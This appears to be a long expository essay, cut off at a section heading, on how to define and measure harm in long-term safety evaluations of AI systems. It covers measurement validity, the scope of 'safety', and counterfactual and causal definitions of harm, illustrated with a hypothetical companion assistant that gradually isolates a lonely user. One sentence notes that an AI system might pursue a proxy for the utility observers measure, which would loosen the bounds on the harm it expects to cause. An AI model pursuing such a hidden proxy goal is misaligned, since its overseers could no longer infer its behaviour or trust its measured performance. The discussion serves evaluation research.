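# Defining and measuring harm for the long-term safety evaluation of AI systems

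## What has to be defined before harm can be measured

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests the system, or studies the people who use it, to find out how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and governments, auditors and academic researchers run their own evaluations. Long-term evaluations cover months or years of use, and the most ambitious also cover effects on later generations. All of these evaluations need a definition of harm. Harm can be provisionally defined as a setback to someone or something that matters. This definition is adequate for discussing harm, but counting harms requires a more precise one.

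Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a general-purpose assistant most evenings for a year. The replies are accurate and polite. When he mentions a quarrel with his sister, the assistant suggests that he ring her. Reviewers who read the transcripts reply by reply find nothing to object to. By the end of the year, he has not rung his sister, and he sees friends once a month instead of once a week.

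Before counting this man's isolation as harm and adding it to a total, an evaluator has to define isolation. It could mean hours spent alone, the number of people he could turn to in trouble, or the feeling of loneliness, and one can change without the others. The evaluator also needs a threshold, since everyone is more isolated in some years than in others. His isolation then has to be compared with his previous year, with that of similar people who have no assistant, or with what it would have been that year without the assistant (the comparison behind what philosophers call counterfactual harm). His friends may have moved away before he began relying on the assistant, in which case he might have been isolated without it too. To calculate a rate, the evaluator also needs the exposure, meaning the number of people and months of use in which the same thing could have happened.

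### Harm, hazard, risk, incident and metric

In this case, the isolation is the harm, if the evaluator can show that it is a setback. A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm but need not. An assistant that offers company at any hour, with no social obligations, is a hazard to some people's friendships, even if most of its users keep their friends.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, take this definition from system safety, an engineering discipline that spread through the nuclear and aviation industries. In that discipline, a safe system may still carry some risk. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, accordingly defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", so someone has to decide what risk is acceptable.

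The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents, in which harm has actually occurred, from hazards, in which harm is only potential. The isolated man's case is hard to classify as an incident. Something bad may have happened to him, but it didn't happen on a particular day, and nobody could record any one reply as the cause.

Specialists also confuse these terms. AIAAIC, a group that records AI incidents, examined how published taxonomies use them, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published the findings. One Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists "security breaches" as a harm alongside monetary loss. Inadequate fail-safes and security breaches are hazards, and an evaluator who counts them as harms will include harms that nobody has suffered and count some real ones twice.

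A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number. One metric for the year in question is the share of replies that reviewers reject, which is zero. Another is minutes of use per day, but it measures exposure, not harm. A loneliness questionnaire given at the start and end of the year comes closer to measuring the harm itself. Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items used to score models, also produce metrics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

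### From a word to a number

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty in scoring democracy, because they disagree about what the word means. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels in going from such a word to a number. The first is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to the word. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, which is one specific version with an explicit definition. They then operationalise that version by building indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases. Applying the indicators produces the scores, which are the fourth level.

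Scoring cases can also lead researchers to revise a definition. Scholars who defined democracy by its electoral procedures found that they were scoring some Central and South American governments highly even though the army kept civilians from controlling whole areas of policy. They amended the definition to require that an elected government also have, to a reasonable degree, the power to rule.

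Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the scheme to generative AI, calling the third level measurement instruments and the fourth measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematise it, they choose particular groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities), adopt a definition from earlier research, and look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes a variable that counts its occurrences in an output, and the sum of the counts is the amount of demeaning text. They then define the instrument by specifying who annotates the outputs, with what guidelines and training, and how to combine the annotations. The last step is to sample outputs from a stated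 population.

For isolation, the same path might start with everything people mean by the word and narrow it to "a lasting fall in the number of people with whom someone has regular personal contact". The instrument could be a contact diary, kept for a week each quarter, and the measurements would be the changes across a sample of users. Someone who objects that a person may choose solitude and be better for it is disputing the concept, while someone who objects that people forget phone calls when they fill in diaries is disputing the instrument. Adcock and Collier insist on keeping such disputes separate. In their example, Mexico before 2000 gets a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy, and nobody can say whether the score is right without knowing which definition of democracy it uses.

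Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build the tests therefore had to use their own definitions, and decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half had no reported validation.

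### Validity and reliability

Psychologists call the attribute a score is meant to reflect a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is named after. A procedure is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated. Adcock and Collier relate validity and reliability to two kinds of error. Random error makes a procedure unreliable, while systematic error, or bias, pushes scores in one direction. Some methodologists think a valid score must be free of both. Others, like Adcock and Collier, use validity to mean only the absence of bias, so noisy scores can still be valid if they are right on average.

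The isolated man shows why the distinction matters. His reviewers may agree about every reply, both this year and next, which would make their metric highly reliable but useless for measuring isolation. A loneliness questionnaire has the opposite problem. One bad week can change a person's answers considerably, but the average over several thousand users may be close to the truth.

Evidence of validity has to be indirect because nobody knows the true amount of an abstract thing to compare a measurement with. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds. For the questionnaire, an evaluator could ask whether the items look sensible to people who have been lonely (face validity) and whether they cover everything in the definition and nothing else (content validity). Scores should agree with other sound measures of isolation (convergent validity) and differ from measures of shyness or low mood (discriminant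 validity). They should also be consistent with what researchers already know about isolation (hypothesis validity) and predict something outside the questionnaire, such as calls to a helpline (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the scores. For example, a developer under pressure to lower them might cut long conversations short, including those in which a nervous user is rehearsing how to talk to his sister.

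*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises a more basic concern about the benchmark HarmBench, which is that "harmful refusal" may not be a single attribute. It argues that a test can measure "harmful refusal" only if a single attribute of that name underlies a model's responses to the test items. The concern is greater for broader labels. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one figure that readers commonly take as the safety of a model, and a figure for "harm" that combined loneliness with leaked bank details would be even harder to interpret.

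### Four demands on a notion of harm

Someone who wants to evaluate a system over a long period needs four separate things from a notion of harm.

One is a definition that evaluators can use to decide cases. Given the facts about the man's year, they should be able to determine whether he was harmed, or at least which missing fact would settle the question.

Evaluators also need a list of the kinds of harm, so that they know where to look and can tell when they have left something out. Such a list does not replace a definition of harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) includes social isolation (H.H4.03) among its 66 kinds of harm. An evaluator can learn from that entry that isolation should be counted, but not whether a particular person is isolated or whether the assistant contributed to it.

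Evaluators also need a scale of severity, because without one a dull month would count as much as a ruined decade. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Finally, the definition has to address time. It has to specify how long to watch for harm, whether temporary harm counts, and how to handle cumulative harm, which arises from a history of use even though no single output is clearly harmful. Standards also change over generations. Adcock and Collier describe this problem in the study of democratisation. By the late twentieth century, scholars considered universal suffrage essential, but applying that standard to the nineteenth century excludes many of the classic early cases. One remedy is to score each period by its own norms. In 2060, an evaluator of AI may have to choose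 between past and current standards for what counts as companionship.

People who want harm to be listable often ask for it to be "enumerable", which can mean at least three things. One is a closed list, which names every admissible kind of harm in advance. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives such a list for incidents: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Totals under a closed list stay comparable from year to year, but new kinds of harm go uncounted. In practice the list is less closed than it looks, because "communities" can cover many kinds of harm and the legal obligations change with the law.

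An extendable list keeps its upper headings and takes new entries below them. Khan and Prithula call harm "explicit, enumerable, and analytically tractable" in this sense. Each addition makes later totals larger than earlier ones even if nothing in the world has changed, unless someone rescores the old records. The third sense is a rule that generates instances. For example, "any sentence that equates a social group with a disease" covers an unlimited number of sentences, including ones its author did not foresee. Such a rule handles new cases best, but only if people can apply it consistently, and a rule as general as "any setback to someone's interests" leaves most of the decision to the judgement of whoever applies it.

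### How broad "safety" should be

Whether the man's year is a matter for safety evaluation depends on what "safety" covers. System safety developed between the 1950s and the 1980s for machines with fixed rules and clear boundaries. Its practitioners worried about physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning has widened since. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, in which terms for harm expand horizontally, to new kinds of thing, and vertically, to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It spread horizontally to the shunning of adults at work, and vertically to milder acts that were neither intentional nor repeated. "AI safety" has spread horizontally to systemic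 injustice and existential risk, and vertically to everyday mental wellbeing.

The main arguments for limiting the definition of harm to physical harm are that people agree on it and that it can be measured. Almost everyone thinks broken bones and polluted rivers are bad, so a regulator can act on them without taking a political side, and inspectors can see and count them.

Fearnley and colleagues would add only psychological harm to the definition. They cite the precedent of social media, where legislators concluded that rules about physical danger were not enough; the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also point to established tools for assessing distress. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which is deliberately broad enough to include frustration and sadness, and they rely on the test of acceptable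 risk to keep trivial cases from making a system unsafe. Much of the difficulty then lies in deciding which risks are acceptable.

Advocates of a wider scope reply that the gravest effects of AI may fall on institutions and groups. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for a definition that would include structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. But John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that safety had come to mean "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this broad use of the term to asking the American workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers. Fearnley and colleagues share the concern that the scope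 is too wide, and add that in practice the methods of risk assessment work poorly on systemic harms because these are indirect, slow, and dependent on politics and economics.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Even the narrowest definition of harm ought to include extinction, since it is physical harm. Fearnley and Habli still treat existential risk as a new kind of concern, because it is speculative and because those who work on it also fear the loss of human agency. Those who prioritize it point to the stakes, since losing control of systems more capable than people might be irreversible. Critics answer that this focus has drawn attention away from decades of work on making systems robust and reliable. Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether widening the concept is progress. They think the widening has pushed developers to state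 which harms they mean, but warn that a loose enough concept lets companies present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety.

Fearnley and colleagues include psychological harm but exclude systemic harm, a distinction that is harder to defend in long-term evaluation than it first appears. The man's isolation falls within their scope if it distresses him. But it also built up slowly and had many causes besides the assistant, which are much the same features that led them to exclude systemic harm. Their method, a bow-tie diagram, starts from an undesired event, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. This works well for their example, a toxic reply, but a year of acceptable replies leaves the analyst with no event to put at the centre.

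## Definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened

Even if every reply an AI system gives over a year is acceptable and no accident occurs, an evaluator can still ask how the year would have gone without those replies. Most philosophical work on harm starts from this kind of question. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. The account also covers events that nobody brings about, such as storms and illnesses. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call it the most widely accepted definition of harm.

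For the isolated man, the comparison is between the year he had and the same year without the assistant. Nobody can observe that other year, so any figure for the harm is an estimate. Philosophers also raise a more basic objection, that the account gives wrong answers even when everyone knows what would have happened.

### Objections to the comparative account

Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes this case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. It is an example of preemption, in which one cause takes effect before another can. A company whose companion app isolates its users could use preemption as a defence if most of them would otherwise have downloaded an equally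 isolating app from a rival. The rival could use the same defence, and on the comparative account neither app would have harmed such users.

Another objection is that the account counts failures to benefit someone as harms. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, while most people would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour. The account also implies that an assistant harms its user when it gives an adequate answer but could have given a brilliant one, so an evaluator who counted such cases would find harm in nearly every conversation.

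When a policy's effects span generations, the most serious objection to the comparative account is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Whether a particular person exists depends on whether her parents met and when they conceived her. A policy that changes how millions of people work, travel and meet will therefore lead, after a few generations, to a different set of people than would otherwise have lived. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that makes life in 2200 much poorer, though still worth living. People born that year cannot say that they would have been better off under the alternative, because they would never have existed, so on the comparative account the policy harms none of them.

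An evaluator could compare the two populations as wholes and report that people in 2200 have worse lives under one policy than different people would have had under the other. This result is usable, but it measures a difference between outcomes and does not identify anyone who is worse off. The evaluator also needs a further rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

In 2012 Bradley concluded that philosophers should give up the concept of harm. He thought the counterexamples to the comparative account seemed to refute it and that no rival account had won support. In the passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions.

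The rival accounts also have difficulties. Elizabeth Harman drops the comparison and holds that one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. The woman of 2200 would then count as harmed if the policy made her ill. Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state. They add that determining whether an action caused a disease still requires counterfactuals. On Matthew Hanser's account, a person suffers harm when he loses some quantity of a basic good or is prevented from gaining it. The isolated man has certainly lost something, but this account gives an evaluator no way to attribute the loss to the assistant.

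Someone who took Bradley's advice would record outcomes such as deaths or hours spent alone, without using the concept of harm. The best argument against this is that a record of outcomes alone omits a distinction people care about.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments give a survival rate of 80%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Doctors still favour treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment.

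Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model to put a number on the difference. The model is a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from its causes and a noise term. The noise represents whatever the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one equation with a fixed value (every patient gets treatment 2, say) and recalculates everything that depends on it. To calculate a counterfactual, the modeller first infers from what actually happened which values of the noise are likely, then sets the action to the alternative and recalculates the outcome with the noise unchanged. Keeping the noise unchanged makes the answer apply to this patient rather than to patients in general.

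Their definition of harm compares the action *a* with a default action, for a user whose preferences a utility function U describes:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen under *a*. Benefit is the same expression with the subtraction reversed. Taking the maximum with zero keeps possible gains from cancelling possible losses. To predict an action's harm, one averages the harm over the action's possible outcomes.

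Their first theorem connects harm to ordinary decision theory:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

This holds because any difference between two numbers equals its positive part minus its negative part. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept an extra unit of harm whenever it brings an extra unit of benefit.

In the medical example, let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and let the default be no treatment. Harm is then the probability that a patient dies under treatment but would have lived without it. The table divides patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment.

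| | Lives either way | Lives only if treated | Dies only if treated | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. The harm figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without treatment as those who would not.

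An agent that cares about the difference can maximise a harm-penalised utility, U − λ × harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts one extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. The expected value of this utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to twenty, make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If the assistant maximises expected return, it multiplies the stake by twenty, so a loss of $100 would become $2,000. If it penalises variance, it never makes the clever trade, and with enough risk aversion it cancels the investment. The variance penalty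 does not separate losses the assistant causes from those the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

Without a causal model, an objective designed to avoid harm can fail when conditions change. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that occurred, as rewards learned from human ratings do. A factual objective could favour treatment 1 by scoring deaths under treatment 2 as worse than other deaths. But suppose the disease changed so that treatment 1 sometimes killed patients and treatment 2 sometimes did nothing, with survival still at 80% for both. The objective would still favour treatment 1, now the harmful one, and retraining on new data with the same objective wouldn't help.

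Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For every factual objective, how actions lead to outcomes can change in such a way that maximising the objective can mean choosing a needlessly harmful action, one for which an alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof assumes only that the user's utility depends to some degree on outcomes, for the default action and two others. It does not establish how likely such a change is or how much harm would follow. Maximising the harm-penalised utility never leads to a needlessly harmful action, whatever the change, but this guarantee requires knowing the causal model of the changed environment, which is a strong assumption.

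They also apply the method to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a dose-response model that draws on a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The default is a dose of zero. The dose that maximises expected improvement is 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. Close to the maximum, small improvements in symptoms come with large increases in harm. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the treatment effect halves the expected harm, and losing 2% removes 90% of it.

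These figures leave out harm from side effects, because the model defines utility as the reduction in symptoms. They also depend on an assumption about how one patient would respond to different doses. Trials can't check this assumption, because they don't show how the same patient would have fared on a different dose at the same time.

### What trial data can identify

The same problem affects the two treatments, whose harms of 0 and 0.1 came from a description of how they work. A researcher with only a randomised trial would see 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either treatment. Nobody would be in both the treated and untreated groups, so the researcher could not calculate the harms from the trial alone.

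Trial results do set limits. The share of patients who die only if treated can't exceed the share who die under treatment, which is 0.2, or the share who survive untreated, which is 0.5. If survival had fallen under treatment, the harm would have to be at least as large as the fall. Writing S₀ for survival under the default and S₁ for survival under treatment, the limits are:

max(0, S₀ − S₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(S₀, 1 − S₁)

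For both treatments, this gives a range from 0 to 0.2. At the upper end, the treatment kills only patients who would otherwise have recovered and saves every patient who would otherwise have died. A larger trial would not narrow the range, which is why statisticians would say that the trial does not identify the harm.

Judea Pearl and Jin Tian worked out limits of this kind in 2000. Nathan Kallus has studied the same quantity under the name "fraction negatively affected". If half of a website's visitors click a button under each of two designs, switching designs may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have made one half start clicking and the other half stop. Information about individuals, such as age or medical history, can tighten the limits. Scott Mueller and Pearl tighten them further by adding data on people who chose their own treatment.

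Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should use the quantity at all, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery, and Sarvet and Stensrud agree. Mueller and Pearl want harm to carry extra weight, and seem to favour treating only if the benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the harm, where λ is the extra weight. In the two-treatment example, benefit always equals harm plus 0.3, so the condition becomes λ × harm < 0.3. Since the harm is at most 0.2, a doctor with λ below 1.5 would treat whatever the true harm was. In such cases, the limits on the harm are enough to decide whether to treat, but not to count the people harmed.

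The range of possible values for the share of users harmed depends on how common the bad outcome is. If one in 10,000 users of an assistant ends up in hospital, the assistant can have put at most one in 10,000 there. Isolation is much more common. Suppose 30% of users become isolated over a year, and so do 30% of similar people without the assistant (a comparison group that evaluators seldom have). The assistant may have isolated nobody, or it may have isolated 30% of its users while preventing isolation in as many others. An evaluator who reported "no effect on isolation" would be right about the average but could miss harm to many individual users.

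Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much harm an AI system expects to cause. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct, and that observers can see its utility, which is either 0 or 1. They prove that observers can then use its behaviour to put limits on the harm it expects. However, the printed formula does not fit their definition of harm. For the two treatments, it gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes treatment 1's harm of zero and is actually the range for the share of patients who survive either way. Applying the older results they build on to their definition gives the limits above, from 0 to 0.2.

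An observer who sees only which treatment the system chooses and how patients fare therefore can't tell whether the system expects to harm nobody or one patient in five. Observers can infer even less about how fair the system believes its decisions to be. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for a counterfactual measure of fairness, behaviour never rules out a belief that the decisions are perfectly fair. Their limits on harm would also be looser if the system were pursuing a proxy for the utility that observers measure.

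### Actual causation and a default utility

The definition of counterfactual harm makes the comparative account precise, but in its basic form it inherits the problem of preemption. Beckers and colleagues start instead from a theory of what it means for one event to cause another, which Halpern had developed with Pearl. Their definition is contrastive. It specifies when doing *x* rather than *x′* caused the outcome *o* rather than *o′*, and it has these conditions:

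- AC1. The action *x* and the outcome *o* both occurred.
- AC2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and switching the action to *x′* produces *o′*, an outcome incompatible with *o*.
- AC3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it would satisfy the other conditions alone.

Each outcome has a utility for the person concerned, and there is a default utility *d*, which is a level of welfare and not an action. The action *x* harms the person if there are an alternative *x′* and an outcome *o′* that meet two conditions:

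- H1. The utility of the actual outcome *o* is below *d*.
- H2. Doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*, and *o* has a lower utility than *o′*.

The harm is strict if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- H3. The outcome that would really have followed from *x′*, with nothing held fixed, is at least as good as *o*.

AC2 handles the Batman case, but the model needs separate variables for his heart stopping and for the cannonball killing him. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if being alive is the default, it also harmed him. The app company's defence fails in the same way. If we hold fixed that the man did not download the rival app and remove the company's app, he keeps his friends.

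Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin in the golf clubs case. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is his welfare without them, and his welfare is not below that. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a set every season, the default would include the clubs and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with tipping: a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

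Their main example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. Under its rules, the car must give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will hit the stationary car in eight. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than hitting the other car would have. Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let the default utility be 1.

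Suppose the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob would be unhurt if we removed the turn into the fence while holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him. H3 fails because doing nothing would in reality have led to the worse crash, so the manufacturer can admit harm and argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved out of danger. If he is right, all three conditions hold for that alternative and the harm is strict. Applying the definition does not settle the argument, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done and how well Bob drives.

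Beckers and colleagues later extended the definition to amounts. For a given contrast, the harm is

max(0, min(*d*, utility of *o′*) − utility of *o*)

and the harm of the action is the largest value over all contrasts that satisfy the causal conditions. Using the smaller of *d* and the utility of *o′* prevents people from counting as harmed because they missed something that nobody could have given them. Suppose a diner owes a $20 tip on a $100 bill, has only $5 in cash, and leaves $1. If each dollar is worth 0.01, the harm to the waiter is 0.04, although he is 0.19 below the default.

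When the circumstances are uncertain, an evaluator could average harm over the possible ones, weighting each by its probability. Beckers and colleagues allow the evaluator to adjust the probabilities first with a weighting function, because people ignore some small risks, such as dying on an ordinary drive, and exaggerate others, as many Americans did with flying after September 2001. For a whole population, they add up the individual harms and apply a penalty if the average harm in some group, chosen in advance, exceeds the general average by more than a set margin. They also suggest separate defaults for harm and benefit, so that a range of outcomes can count as neither. These refinements are reasonable, but each requires an evaluator to choose and defend another number.

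The two definitions give different figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and assume that the treatments' effects are independent. Treatment 2 then harms 20% of patients, because it caused every death that followed it, including the deaths of people the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. The other definition also ranks treatment 1 as less harmful, but on that definition it harms nobody.

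### Who chooses the default

Beckers and colleagues object that if doing nothing is the default, a hospital that treats no one harms no one. On their own definition and assumptions, withholding both treatments would harm 46% of patients, since half would die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those. The objection is fair against a rule that only minimises harm relative to no treatment. It is weaker against the decision rule Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts utility. That rule favours no treatment over treatment 2 only when λ is above 3 (0.5 > 0.8 − 0.1λ).

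A second dispute concerns a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, which Beckers and colleagues consider absurd. Richens and colleagues answer that we should compare the outcome with giving no drug when asking whether the drug harmed the patient, and compare the doctor's action with the guidelines when asking whether the doctor was negligent. In their view, a question about harm is incomplete until the default is specified, just as a question about whether a treatment is effective is incomplete until we say what it is being compared with.

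Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a more general, path-specific version of their definition, which ignores selected routes from the action to the outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. If the analyst ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, then Alice harmed Bob under this definition. Richens and colleagues use two cases to argue that analysts need to be able to choose which paths to ignore. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The causal models are identical except for the labels, yet most people think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first case. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total. Beckers and colleagues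 object that analysts can choose paths to get the result they want, but their own definition can separate the two cases only through the default utility, which the analyst also chooses.

Holding facts fixed also creates a problem, as Richens and colleagues show with the case of a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer had attempted a rescue, the soldier lives. The definition of Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

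The same technique offers an answer to the non-identity problem, which concerns harm to future generations. If we hold fixed that the woman born in 2200 exists and change the energy policy, her life goes better. If the default is a life better than hers, the policy harmed her, but the harm is not strict as long as her actual life is better for her than never existing. The path-specific definition gives a similar result if the analyst ignores the policy's effect on who is born. Both definitions compare her actual life with her life in a world that could not have come about, where she exists without the policy that led to her birth. Relying on an impossible world is also what seems wrong in the soldier's case, so anyone who counts harm to future people this way has to explain why we may hold a person's existence fixed but not the first sharpshooter's behaviour.

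Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose as a strength. That is reasonable in philosophical analysis, where it is useful to make a disagreement explicit, but in a safety evaluation the person who chooses may have an interest in the result. The car manufacturer avoided a finding of strict harm by describing its car as having two options, and a developer that evaluates its own model is in a similar position. It would help if evaluators published the default and the list of alternatives before collecting data, and reported results under more than one default. The figures for treatment 1 range from 0 to 16%, which suggests how much the result could depend on the choice of default.

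### Harm over a sequence of actions

Richens and colleagues define harm for one agent that takes one action, though they expect the definition to extend to sequences. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which even two steps make harm harder to attribute. Barney, who has a painful disease, takes pill A on Monday but, because of a mistaken belief, does not take pill B on Tuesday, and he is only partly cured. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. Taking pill A did not harm him, since the alternative was worse. If the default is a full cure, he was harmed by not taking pill B. An evaluator who looked only at Monday's choice and Wednesday's symptoms could easily attribute the harm to Monday's choice.

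Cumulative harm is harder to attribute. Suppose the isolated man talked to his assistant on 300 evenings, and would have kept his friends if he had done so on fewer than 200. If he had skipped any one evening, he would still be isolated, so the counterfactual harm of each evening is zero, and these harms add up to zero. But the harm of the whole year is positive, because he would not be isolated if he had skipped every evening. An evaluator who checked replies one at a time would miss this harm even with a perfect causal model.

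The definition of Beckers and colleagues handles this case a little better. Any 101 of the evenings together satisfy the causal conditions, because without them he would have had only 199. Every evening is therefore part of a great many causes, although none is a cause by itself. But in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether harm occurred probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because most models will be small or will contain many interchangeable parts. The computation for a year of evenings is manageable if they are all alike, but much less so if what he said in March affected what the assistant suggested in June.

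The default also becomes harder to specify as the sequence grows. For a single reply, it can be another reply, such as a refusal, but for a year of conversations it has to be a policy that determines what happens each evening, given what has already happened under that policy. The default could be no assistant, an assistant that ends conversations after half an hour, or the previous version of the same product. The man would have responded differently to each, and after a few weeks his messages would no longer resemble the ones in the transcripts. The evaluator then needs to model his whole social life as well as the assistant.

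The default may change over longer periods. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medication that keeps him stable at a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that will probably cure him but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, staying on the medication causes a harm of about 0.5. Once he is used to his condition, they think 0.5 is a reasonable default, and staying on the medication then causes no harm. This makes sense for a patient who has come to terms with an illness. But if evaluators applied the same reasoning to companion apps over twenty years, they would measure less and less harm in a population that gradually lost its friendships, because people would get used to having fewer. An evaluator who keeps the original default avoids that result, but has to justify judging people by expectations they no longer have.

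## Whether a specification of harm can be complete

After choosing a definition of harm and a default, an evaluator could try to write a specification that gives the right verdict on every case that might arise. Several researchers have argued that this is impossible. Their arguments come from information theory, computability theory and the economics of contracts, and those from the first two fields rule out less than they appear to.

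### Young's impossibility argument

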